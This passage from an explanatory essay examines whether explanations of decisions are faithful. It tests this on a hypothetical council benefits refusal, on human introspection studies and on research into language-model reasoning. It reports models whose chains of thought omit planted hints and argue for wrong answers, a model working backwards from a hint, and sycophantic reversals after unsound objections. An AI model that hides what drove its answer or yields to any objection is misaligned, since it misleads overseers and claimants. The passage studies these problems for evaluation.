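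This correction matters when a decider is easy to predict. A caseworker who strictly applies the rulebook might be 98% predictable from it, so even a flawless explanation could improve predictions by only two percentage points. Without the correction, she would score lower than an erratic colleague whose explanations make decisions only slightly easier to predict. Normalising helps, but as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, the result becomes unstable when there is so little room for improvement.

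The score also depends on which altered cases the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing one feature at a time misses how features interact, that random edits produce nonsense, and that distant cases test the reader's general knowledge. They use real cases that differ from the original in at most two features.

Scores also depend on who reads the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as readers, but many studies use only models because they are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that model readers seemed mostly to solve the task themselves and changed few predictions when given an explanation. A low score may therefore mean that the reader ignored a good explanation. When the researchers hid the names of the possible answers to keep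 readers from solving the task themselves, the highest-scoring "explanation" was one that merely revealed those names. The reader's ability also matters. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak readers but hurt strong ones.

### Discrimination between objections

Now suppose that Nadia objects. Call an objection sound if it shows that the decision is wrong under the rules, as hers does if the £2,000 is exempt and nothing else disqualifies her. The measure is:

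discrimination = probability of reversal after a sound objection − probability of reversal after an unsound one

Suppose the model reverses 95% of its refusals after sound objections and 90% after unsound ones. Its score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The caseworker reverses 30% and 10%, for a score of 0.20. The model reverses its refusals far more often, but mostly because it accepts almost any objection, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

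Medical statisticians already use this subtraction, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests. Siegel and colleagues' 2025 paper uses it for explanations, subtracting the rate at which they mention uninfluential factors from the rate at which they mention influential ones.

Nadia, who has a sound objection, would still rather face the model, because it has a 95% chance of reversing her refusal. Whether the council should also prefer the model depends on the mix of objections it receives. If there are 100 sound objections to wrong refusals and 100 unsound objections to correct ones, the model leaves five wrong refusals in place and overturns 90 correct ones, making 95 errors. The caseworker leaves 70 wrong refusals in place and overturns 10 correct ones, making 80 errors. But with only 20 unsound objections, the model makes 23 errors and the caseworker makes 72. Discrimination reliably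 identifies the better decider only if both kinds of objection are equally common and a wrongful grant is as bad as a wrongful refusal. Reports should therefore always give both reversal rates alongside the difference between them.

Before the test is run, someone has to decide which objections are sound. This is easy for the exemption and much harder for "exceptional hardship". The unsound objections should match the sound ones in length, tone and confidence, or a decider that only rewards well-written letters will appear to recognise good arguments. The unsound objections should also challenge correct decisions, because if Nadia argues badly for money she is owed, reversing the decision is not a mistake.

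### Correction rate

Most people who receive a wrong decision may never object to it, so the last measure starts from all the wrong decisions:

correction rate = probability that a wrong decision is challenged × probability that the challenge succeeds

Suppose the council wrongly refuses payments to 200 people, 20 of them appeal, and the council reverses 16 of those refusals. The success rate on appeal is 80%, but only 10% of the people appealed, so the correction rate is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, and 184 people still don't have the money they were owed.

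Appeal records alone can't show this because they don't include people who never appealed. Someone would have to re-decide a random sample of unchallenged refusals. The formula also leaves out corrections that nobody asked for. If Nadia's win led the council to reopen every file with a disability back payment, any resulting corrections would have to be added.

A council could raise its correction rate by reversing every refusal that anyone challenges, so the rate should be reported with discrimination, meaning how well the council tells wrong refusals from correct ones. The number of errors should be reported too. A decider that makes three mistakes and corrects none has a correction rate of zero, yet it leaves far fewer people worse off than the council with its 184.

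The correction rate depends largely on factors other than who decides. Suppose that wrongly refused people always raise sound objections, and that 10% of them object. With the reversal rates above, the model's correction rate is 9.5% and the caseworker's is 3%, even though the caseworker scores higher on discrimination. But if clear appeal instructions on the caseworker's letters led 40% to object, her rate would rise to 12%. A fair comparison has to use the same letter and the same procedure for both.

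### Why the rankings differ

Even measures of the same property can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three published tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the facts that the explanation cites and checks whether the decision stays the same. Another deletes those facts and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has either excess savings or an old refusal note, and Nadia has both. A letter that cites only her savings passes the first test, because the savings are enough for a refusal. It fails the second, because the model would still refuse her over the note. The paper concludes that the choice of test must depend on the explanation's purpose. The deletion test seems more useful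 to someone who suspects a hidden reason.

Scores on measures of explanations can differ even more from scores on measures of results. Report accuracy, disclosure rate and counterfactual predictability do not measure whether a decision was right. A caseworker who refuses everyone whose surname begins with K, admits it in every letter and ignores all appeals would score highly on all three. Her correction rate would be zero, as would her discrimination between sound and unsound objections. A model could have the opposite scores if it gave boilerplate reasons unrelated to its computation but reversed its decision after every sound objection and no unsound one.

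Explanations can still affect results by changing how likely someone is to object. If Nadia's letter had mentioned the note, she might have appealed on that ground. A more faithful letter could therefore raise the correction rate without making the decider better at judging objections.

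## Do people know the reasons for their own decisions?

Nadia's caseworker can write a faithful letter only if she knows why she refused the claim. Psychologists have tested such self-knowledge since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, they influence people's choices without drawing attention to the influence, then ask people for their reasons.

### The stocking experiment

In the most famous example, from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They asked which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They attributed their choices to the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said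 no.

By the measures set out earlier, the disclosure rate here is zero, because nobody mentioned the position. That holds even though we can't tell which individual choices the position changed.

The researchers made this finding by accident while trying, and failing, to influence shoppers with smell. They also acknowledged looking for situations in which people would be wrong, although they were bad at predicting which factors would matter. The experiments can therefore show that people sometimes miss an influence on their choices, but not how often this happens in everyday life.

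People also reported influences that hadn't affected them. In another of the experiments, some students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. They rated the film no lower than other students did, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. A mistake like this could lead someone to challenge a decision on the wrong grounds. If the caseworker sincerely blamed a noisy office for her refusal, Nadia might ask for a review somewhere quieter, but the new reviewer would still read the old note.

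Nisbett and Wilson argued that when someone asks us why we did something, we judge what would be a plausible cause, using theories of behaviour we share with the people around us, rather than consulting a memory of the process. For example, a fine weave seems a more plausible reason for liking a pair of stockings than their place on a table. The answers will often be right, because the shared theories are often right. Giving them can feel like introspection, but a stranger could give the same answers.

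Nisbett and a colleague, N. Bellows, tested this in an experiment much closer to Nadia's case. Women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged the applicant's character and ability, then said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Another group, who never saw the file, predicted how much facts like these would influence them.

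| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and the facts' real effects | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers described the influences on their judgement of intelligence almost perfectly, but they had almost no idea what had influenced their other judgements. The outsiders were about as accurate as the readers on every judgement. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that we should credit people with awareness of an influence only if they report it more accurately than outsiders who have a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues' test for introspection in models is based on a similar idea.

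The caseworker's stated reason could still be true if it was inferred from the rules rather than found by introspection. Nadia should worry more that readers were accurate about intelligence, where people broadly agree on what counts as evidence, but inaccurate about looser qualities such as flexibility. A savings limit is even clearer than intelligence, but "exceptional hardship" is as loose as flexibility, and a challenger most needs the true reasons when the test is vague.

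However, these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each one compares only five averages, one for each fact, so a single odd result could change it a lot. Averages also don't show whether an individual reader knew what had influenced her. In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the experiment and argued that readers did have some insight into their own judgements.

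### Did the shoppers get anything wrong?

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) defended the shoppers. People tend to look at a row of options one at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer it". If the pairs are identical, she will end up preferring the rightmost one, and she will have chosen it by judging quality, as she said. Position only determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. The researchers who ran the shopping study didn't ask whether the shoppers compared the pairs in sequence, so they didn't show that the shoppers lacked self-knowledge.

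*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the related objection that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and argues that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

This may show that the shopper knows their own reasons, but it does little for someone who has lost out. If the council can afford one more hardship grant and the caseworker applies the shopper's rule to a pile of four equally needy applicants, the last applicant gets the money. She could honestly write that she had compared all four cases on need, without mentioning that the other three lost because of the order of the pile. They need to know what made the difference, and repeating the process with the pile reshuffled would reveal it even if the caseworker could not recall it.

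Newell and Shanks also dispute the claim that outsiders can explain a choice as well as the people who made it. They cite three experiments from the 1980s in which people explained or predicted their own responses better than observers could. More recent work on attribute weights, such as that of Morris and colleagues, also credits people with more insight into their own choices. Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence that unconscious influences matter much in decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that this research is only as good as its measures of awareness, but think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influence.

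How accurately people report their reasons also depends on when they are asked. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to while they work on a problem, for example by thinking aloud. A "why" question afterwards often asks about something they never attended to, so they have to infer an answer. Nisbett and Wilson had already said that their experiments showed only that people often couldn't report accurately when questioned seconds or minutes later, and didn't prove that they never could. A caseworker who thought aloud while reading Nadia's file would therefore provide better evidence of her reasons than her letter. She still might not mention the note if it had made her read the bank statement more suspiciously without her noticing.

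Wilson later retreated from the strongest claims. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he still held that people have to infer the causes of responses that arise outside awareness. But he accepted that when conscious thinking produces a response, people have privileged access to its cause, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about such cases. On this view, a caseworker who consciously compared £7,400 with £6,000 knows that she did so, but may not know whether the note had already made her want to refuse.

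### Explaining a choice that you didn't make

The stocking experiment can't show that any particular shopper was mistaken, because she might have preferred the same pair wherever it lay. Researchers can catch an individual giving a false reason only if they know what really happened in her case.

Studies of split-brain patients meet this condition. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, which largely stops information passing between them. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a picture of a chicken claw to the half of a patient's brain that controls speech, and a snowy scene to the other half. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. When they asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his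 brain that produced this answer had received no information about the snow. The case shows that someone can give a sensible reason without any access to the real one, although here major surgery had cut off that access.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 ordinary people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. For three of these pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

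The researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants reported only 46 of these, or 13%, at the time. Adding those that came out in interviews afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. In most of the other cases, people explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers called this "choice blindness". It surprised the participants too. Among those who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had switched the photographs.

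Some of the reasons fitted only the face that had been swapped in, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman cited dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent raters compared the reasons for swapped and unswapped choices and found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain they were. Johansson and colleagues therefore raised the radical possibility that confabulation is normal and that we should need evidence to think a report is truthful. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was very widely cited but that nobody had an experimental programme that followed it up. They saw their own work as continuing that line of research.

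The radical conclusion doesn't follow from the similarity. A real signature is still real even if a good forgery looks like it. But Nadia can't tell from her letter's tone whether the reason it gives is the real one, because the caseworker could sound just as certain and give just as much detail if she had made it up.

### People who notice and stay silent

Many participants may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore. Participants reported 16.9% of the swaps at the time, and only 12 people reported any. Another 12 described the swaps afterwards, when a form asked whether they had noticed any problems with the task, bringing the total to three-quarters of the group. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness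 in Adolescents and Children* (2014), Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues swapped one choice for each of 87 German school pupils. About 10% reported the swap at the time and more than half did so later. Some of these later reports may be guesses, since the researchers had by then told the pupils that some people's choices had been changed.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments designed to separate noticing a swapped choice from reporting it. In the first, 41 people viewed 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and picked the one in each pair that they thought other people had rated more beautiful. For eight pairs, the computer then displayed the photograph they had rejected. They looked at it for five seconds while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise, and then explained "their" choice aloud. Afterwards,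 the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. The second experiment used the same procedure with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 185 (56%) | 110 (60%) |
| Identified afterwards | 277 (84%) | 80 (43%) |
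| Not reported at the time but identified afterwards | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |

(The last row leaves out a few cases in which the researchers couldn't tell whether the participant had reported the swap.)

In both experiments, people's pupils widened more for swapped photographs than for unswapped ones, whether or not they said anything at the time. The researchers could tell swapped from unswapped cases from the pupils alone, with 66% accuracy for the colour photographs and 61% for the faces, but they couldn't predict who would speak up. The evidence is thinner for swaps that people never reported, even afterwards. The widening for these was reliable in the experiment with faces but not in the one with colour photographs, which had only 16 usable recordings of unreported swaps.

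Ten of the 41 people in the photograph experiment didn't report any swaps at the time, but later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. People who reported only some of the swaps usually explained not reporting the others by saying they thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant said something like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for choosing it.

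Grassi and colleagues conclude that many people notice a swap but don't report it. They estimate that people noticed 135 of the 206 unreported swaps across both experiments, or about 66%, and that up to 80% of the people in the photograph experiment noticed at least one swap without reporting it.

The case is strong for the colour photographs, where people wrongly picked out fewer than one unswapped pair each on average. It is weaker for the faces, where people wrongly picked out nearly two pairs each and failed to identify 71% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Someone looking at both photographs on the sheet could also work out which she would have preferred and infer a swap. Pupil widening doesn't rule this out, because pupils may respond to something the person hasn't consciously noticed. Other researchers who saw similar widening attributed it to mental effort.

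We also can't apply these rates to the original experiment. Johansson and colleagues had interviewed participants to find those who noticed a swap without saying so, and let anyone who suspected something sort through the photographs for swaps. These interviews roughly doubled the number of known detections, but about three-quarters of the swaps still went undetected. Grassi and colleagues reply that a convincing card trick gives people good reason to doubt their own memories, and that accusing an experimenter face to face is awkward. Both could be true, which would make it unclear how much of the original effect came from people who didn't notice and how much from people who did but kept quiet or talked themselves out of it.

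Even if every silent participant had noticed the swap, they might not have known why they chose the original photograph. Noticing a swap only requires remembering which photograph you chose. Someone who protests that she picked the beach could still be wrong about what attracted her to it.

### What silence means for a challenge

Suppose the caseworker decided to grant Nadia's claim, but a clerical error turned the decision into a refusal, and the council's system then prompted the caseworker to write the letter. If the caseworker doesn't notice the change, she will look at the file, see the savings figure and sincerely explain a refusal she never made. This is confabulation, and she would probably give the same answer if asked again.

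If she is a silent detector, she may feel sure that she granted the claim, assume that she pressed the wrong key or that a supervisor overruled her, and write the same letter. Grassi and colleagues call this confabulating too, but it doesn't fit the definition used here because she doesn't believe that the reason she gives was hers. Whether she is lying depends on what she thinks the letter is for, since she might see her job as justifying whatever outcome is on the screen.

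Nadia's letter is equally unfaithful in both cases, but her chances are better with the silent detector, who knows something that could win the appeal. A direct question, such as "Is this the decision you made?", might bring it out. In the photograph experiment, 30 of the 41 people described the swaps as soon as the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special. But a caseworker who fears blame might be less open with her manager, and Nadia may have no right to ask the question herself. In the United States, the Morgan ruling would usually prevent her from asking it.

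Asking people what they originally decided may be better than asking "why did you refuse?". Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate the likeability of faces on a ten-point scale. The researchers then showed each person their ratings, with three of them altered by three points. People noticed 40.5% of the alterations. Later, the researchers told them that some ratings had been changed and asked for the originals. People gave the altered rating only about 3% of the time and came within a point of the original 85% of the time. Those who had missed an alteration did about as well as those who had noticed it.

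Some participants may have rated the faces afresh instead of remembering their earlier ratings. A fresh judgment would be just as useful in an appeal. If a reviewer showed the caseworker the refusal of Nadia's claim and asked her to defend it, she would probably find a reason, but if he hid the outcome and asked her to decide again, she might grant the claim. Hiding the outcome would catch a clerical error but not prejudice, because the note would still be in the file.

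### People who decide about others

Unlike shoppers choosing stockings or students choosing faces, judges, doctors and recruiters are trained to make their decisions and have something to lose by making them badly. Researchers have compared what some of these professionals say about their decisions with what they do.

Nisbett and Wilson discuss Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review, which mostly covered studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. The psychologists diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality test, and the brokers rated shares using figures such as the price-to-earnings ratio. Every study that compared the weight people said they gave each factor with the weight estimated from their decisions found serious discrepancies. But almost every study also found some agreement, which was more than Nisbett and Wilson had found nearly anywhere else.

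Nisbett and Wilson explained this by training. Clinicians learn which scores indicate which illness, so they could list accurate weights before seeing any patients. To test this explanation, Nisbett and Wilson proposed asking each professional what weights a typical colleague uses. If a broker's description of a typical colleague predicts her own choices as well as her description of herself does, her self-description adds nothing. Experience may not help much either. In a study of only 13 stockbrokers by Slovic and colleagues, those with longer careers tended to describe their own weights less accurately.

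Doctors also seem to overstate how much they consider. In 1995, Jonathan Evans, Clare Harries and colleagues asked 35 British general practitioners how likely they would be to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to 130 imaginary patients. The doctors tended to say they had used more of the patients' details than the weights fitted to their decisions suggested. This could be partly an artefact, since a detail that mattered slightly might not show up in 130 decisions. If the caseworker similarly claimed to have weighed ten facts when only three had mattered, Nadia could waste her appeal disputing the other seven.

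The best-known comparisons between the reasons people give and the decisions they make come from courts. In the 1970s, Vladimir Konečni and Ebbe Ebbesen studied sentencing in San Diego. Judges described it as a complex task in which they considered many facts about each offender. But when the researchers analysed court files, four factors accounted for most of the variation in sentences: the crime, the offender's record, whether the offender had been in custody before conviction, and the probation officer's recommendation. The judges followed that recommendation in more than four-fifths of cases. An offender who wanted a different sentence might have done better to challenge the probation report than the judge's stated reasons.

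Mandeep Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, observed more than 300 bail hearings at two London courts. The law required magistrates to consider matters such as the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's record and community ties, and magistrates generally say that they balance everything relevant. Dhami compared a model that weighed all the facts with a simpler one that checked first whether the prosecution had opposed bail or requested conditions, then whether the previous court had imposed conditions or custody, and then whether the police had. As soon as one of these was true, the simpler model predicted that the magistrates would also refuse bail or impose conditions. It predicted decisions better than the other model at both courts, and at one it was right about 92% of the time. Dhami concluded that the magistrates were "passing the buck".

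Neither study proves that the judges or magistrates misdescribed their reasons. Prosecutors tend to oppose bail when the charge is serious and the defendant has a long record. Magistrates who carefully weighed those facts would agree with the prosecution most of the time, so a model that used only the prosecution's position would predict their decisions well. The same difficulty arises when applicants with low incomes also have large arrears. The studies also compare what judges and magistrates say in general with patterns across many hearings. They don't compare the reasons a bench gave for a particular decision with what caused it.

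An experiment can separate the factors that influence a decision, but it may also change how people decide. In 1975, Ebbesen and Konečni gave 18 judges invented bail cases in which the facts varied independently. The defendant's ties to the community had the largest effect on the amount of bail. In real hearings, the prosecutor's recommendation mattered most and community ties had little direct effect. A council that tested its caseworkers on invented files might learn only how they decide when they have time to think and know that someone is studying them.

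In a hiring experiment published in 2004, Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked male students, rather than recruiters, to choose between two candidates for a construction industry job, one with more education and the other with more experience. About three-quarters of the students picked the better-educated candidate when that candidate was a man, but fewer than half did when the candidate was a woman, and students in the second group also rated education as less important. Each student could cite a respectable criterion, and for some it may have been the true reason. The influence of sex appears only when the groups are compared, so a rejected woman given one of these explanations would have had nothing obvious to contest.

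### From faces to files

Nadia's caseworker has some advantages over someone choosing between faces. "Grant" and "refuse" are hard to mix up, and Grassi and colleagues found that people reported more swaps when the two faces differed more in attractiveness. The council's rules also specify which fact should count. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their reasons accurately when they apply clear rules and get regular feedback, and gave university admissions officers as an example. If the letter says Nadia's savings were over the limit, the caseworker probably did compare the two figures.

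Higher stakes may help less. Sauerland and colleagues told some of the pupils that their headmaster would use their choices when he bought new classroom chairs. These pupils reported 11% of the swaps at the time, compared with just under 10% among pupils who thought nothing depended on their choices.

The rules can also make a hidden influence harder to see. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people cite whatever seems a plausible cause, and a savings limit is always a plausible cause of a refusal. The old note doesn't seem like one, because the caseworker knows it has no bearing on the claim. She is therefore likely to overlook its influence, for the same reason that shoppers overlooked the position of the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to miss the effects of the order in which they see things and of contrast with what came before. Nadia's £7,400 might look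 more suspicious straight after a fraudulent claim than after an honest one, and few caseworkers would think to mention the previous claim in a letter.

The delay before an appeal is also longer than in these experiments, where participants usually explained themselves within seconds. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped as time passed. By the time of an appeal, the caseworker may have decided hundreds of other claims, and she will have to work out her reasons from the file, much as Nadia's adviser could.

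## Do models' explanations report what produced their answers?

Researchers test models' explanations much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers. They influence a model's answer, ask for an explanation and check whether it includes the influence. With a model, they can also run the same question with and without the influence, so they don't have to compare one group of people with another.

### Planting a hint

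The influence is usually a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a line such as "the answer is C" added. If the model switches to C, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these explanations that do. In the example of Nadia's council, the old note would be the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct choice always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought didn't mention the pattern. Instead, they contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers, much as the shoppers praised the quality of whichever stockings they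 had picked.

Those models wrote out their reasoning only when told to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before every answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. So in most cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint influenced the answer.

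These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study, but James Chua and Owain Evans, also in 2025, found that it mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training in reasoning. The 2026 figure for thinking text in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, given earlier, is higher still. These figures can't be read as progress over time, because the models and the hints both changed. For its 2026 models, OpenAI publishes a different score that can't be converted into an acknowledgement rate.

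### Was it really the hint?

A model picks its words partly at random, so it might have switched to C even without the hint. To account for this, OpenAI runs each question 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it, then subtracts one rate from the other (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

Suppose the model refuses Nadia's claim in 6 of 30 runs without the old note and in 24 of 30 runs with it. The note raises the refusal rate from 0.2 to 0.8, a difference of 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, so the note accounts for about three-quarters of the refusals that occur when it is in the file. This result concerns Nadia's own case, unlike the same calculation for 200 caseworkers.

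Even with thirty runs, a hint that has no effect will seem to have a positive one in about half of these experiments, by chance. Keeping only the questions with large apparent effects introduces another error, because it selects questions where chance exaggerated the effect. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of the runs to select questions where the effect is clearly above zero, and calculate the score from the other 40%. In their earlier results, one model's reasoning had seemed to become less revealing during training. With the new method, too few questions showed a real effect to support any score for that period, so the apparent decline was an artefact.

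Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that it affects how accurately models predict, so a model may decide differently when it also has to explain its decision. To find out whether the note matters, the council should test the model with exactly the instructions it uses for real claims.

### Carrying the one

A hint experiment can show that an explanation left something out, but not how the model reached its answer. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which "features" contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers can match to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

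They found two routes operating at once:

1. One route produced a rough estimate. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 pointed to a total of around 92.
2. The other dealt only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 acted like an entry in a memorised table, which gives a total ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two results. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

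When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The tracing had found no such procedure. The two probably differed because the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations but had to find its own way of doing it, and nothing in its training required the description to match the method. Nisbett and Wilson thought something similar about people.

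The model's reply fully justifies its answer, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that 95 is right. If the model had answered 85, they could have used the same steps to find the mistake. Nadia needs this kind of help with the missed exemption. But the reply could mislead an engineer who wanted to know why the model had answered 85. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, so an engineer who relied on the model's account of its method would look for a fault in the carrying, when the real fault would probably be in the rough estimate.

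The model described its method only after it had answered, so this is better evidence about self-explanations than about chain of thought, although Barez and colleagues treat it as a chain-of-thought failure. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case that does involve a chain of thought, in which they gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation of 4, but the tracing indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, writing down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A caseworker who had already decided to refuse Nadia and then searched the file for grounds could produce notes that looked just as orderly.

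This kind of tracing is still limited. The researchers study a simplified stand-in for the model, they label the features by their own interpretation, and they reported satisfying results for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried.

### What each failure leaves intact

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. They use these to classify the ways a chain of thought can go wrong, and they consider some failures more serious than others.

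| Failure | Example | Conditions it breaks | How to detect it | What the chain is still worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a biased answer | A planted hint decides the answer, and the chain argues for it on other grounds | Relevance, dependence, completeness | Rerun the case without the hint | It misleads readers about the cause |
| Correcting an error silently | The chain gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct 13 | Relevance, completeness, soundness | Read the steps closely | The answer is right, but the written route may be wrong |
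| Taking a hidden shortcut | The model uses a memorised table to add 36 and 59 | Completeness | Examine the model's internal activity | It can be useful if someone checks it |

One way to test whether a written reasoning step affects a model's answer is to replace the step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step probably had little influence on it.

Such tests can mislead because models often have several ways to reach the same answer. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from Tamera Lanham and colleagues, someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answers 12. The deleted line might have contributed to the original answer, with the model reaching 12 another way once the line was gone. The same difficulty arises when Nadia has both excess savings and an old refusal on file.

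Barez and colleagues call a chain with a hidden shortcut "lossy, not false". That seems right when the model also used the written steps, but too generous for the explanation that included carrying the 1, because the tracing showed no sign of that step.

Nadia's chances of finding the mistake depend on what kind it is. If the old note decided her claim and the chain covers only her savings, she needs someone to rerun the case. If the chain shows the exempt £2,000 being subtracted to leave £5,400, followed by a refusal because she has more than £6,000, she can find the mistake by reading it. The chain is then useful to her even if it doesn't accurately describe any of the model's computation.

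### Reports that change with the wording

If a self-explanation is only a plausible story, it should change when the surrounding words suggest a different story, even if nothing else has changed. Szeider (2026) tested this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model had to submit data, and a program rejected every attempt, giving a new reason each time. At each step, the model also rated its own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

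In some runs, the model could use a tool described as clearing its internal caches and returning it to a neutral state. The tool did neither, and the task stayed impossible. Even so, the models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after they used it. In one run, Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (a rating of 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (a 3). A neutral tool for checking the system's status had smaller effects, and none on Opus 4.5.

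Szeider then kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral. The ratings fell by 1.29 points, so the description alone was enough to produce the effect. He also told the models to ignore such language and report only on their progress with the task, but the effect persisted in two of the four models.

The models chose when to use the tool, and its description recommended it at moments of strain, so part of the fall may just be unusually high ratings drifting back down. Szeider also allows that the description could have changed an internal state that the ratings reported accurately, much as a sugar pill can make a patient feel better. And a rating of strain isn't a reason for a decision. Models can report other things about themselves more accurately, such as how much weight they give each attribute when making a choice.

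The method would still be useful to Nadia's council. It could change the note from "previous claim refused" to "previous claim closed without payment", which makes no difference under the rules, and compare the letters. If the model gave a new reason for the same refusal each time the council reworded an irrelevant note, nobody should rely on those reasons.

### How many researchers rely on the chain of thought?

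Barez and colleagues examined whether researchers take this problem into account. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and had GPT-4o sort them by how much they relied on it. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain accurately describing the model's reasoning. Another 15.2% presented the chain to readers as an explanation, but their methods and safety arguments did not depend on it. The proportion that relied on the chain did not decline over the period.

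The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, at 14 of 35 papers on medical AI and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, but that is too few papers to conclude much from.

GPT-4o worked from excerpts rather than whole papers, although Barez and colleagues added checks for these fields. Nearly all the papers also came out before Chen, Benton and colleagues reported their results, so the survey doesn't show that researchers ignored those results. But Turpin and colleagues' experiment had been public since 2023. A council that bought a system based on such research might well believe that the chain of thought records why each applicant lost.

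### Do hint tests make models look worse than they are?

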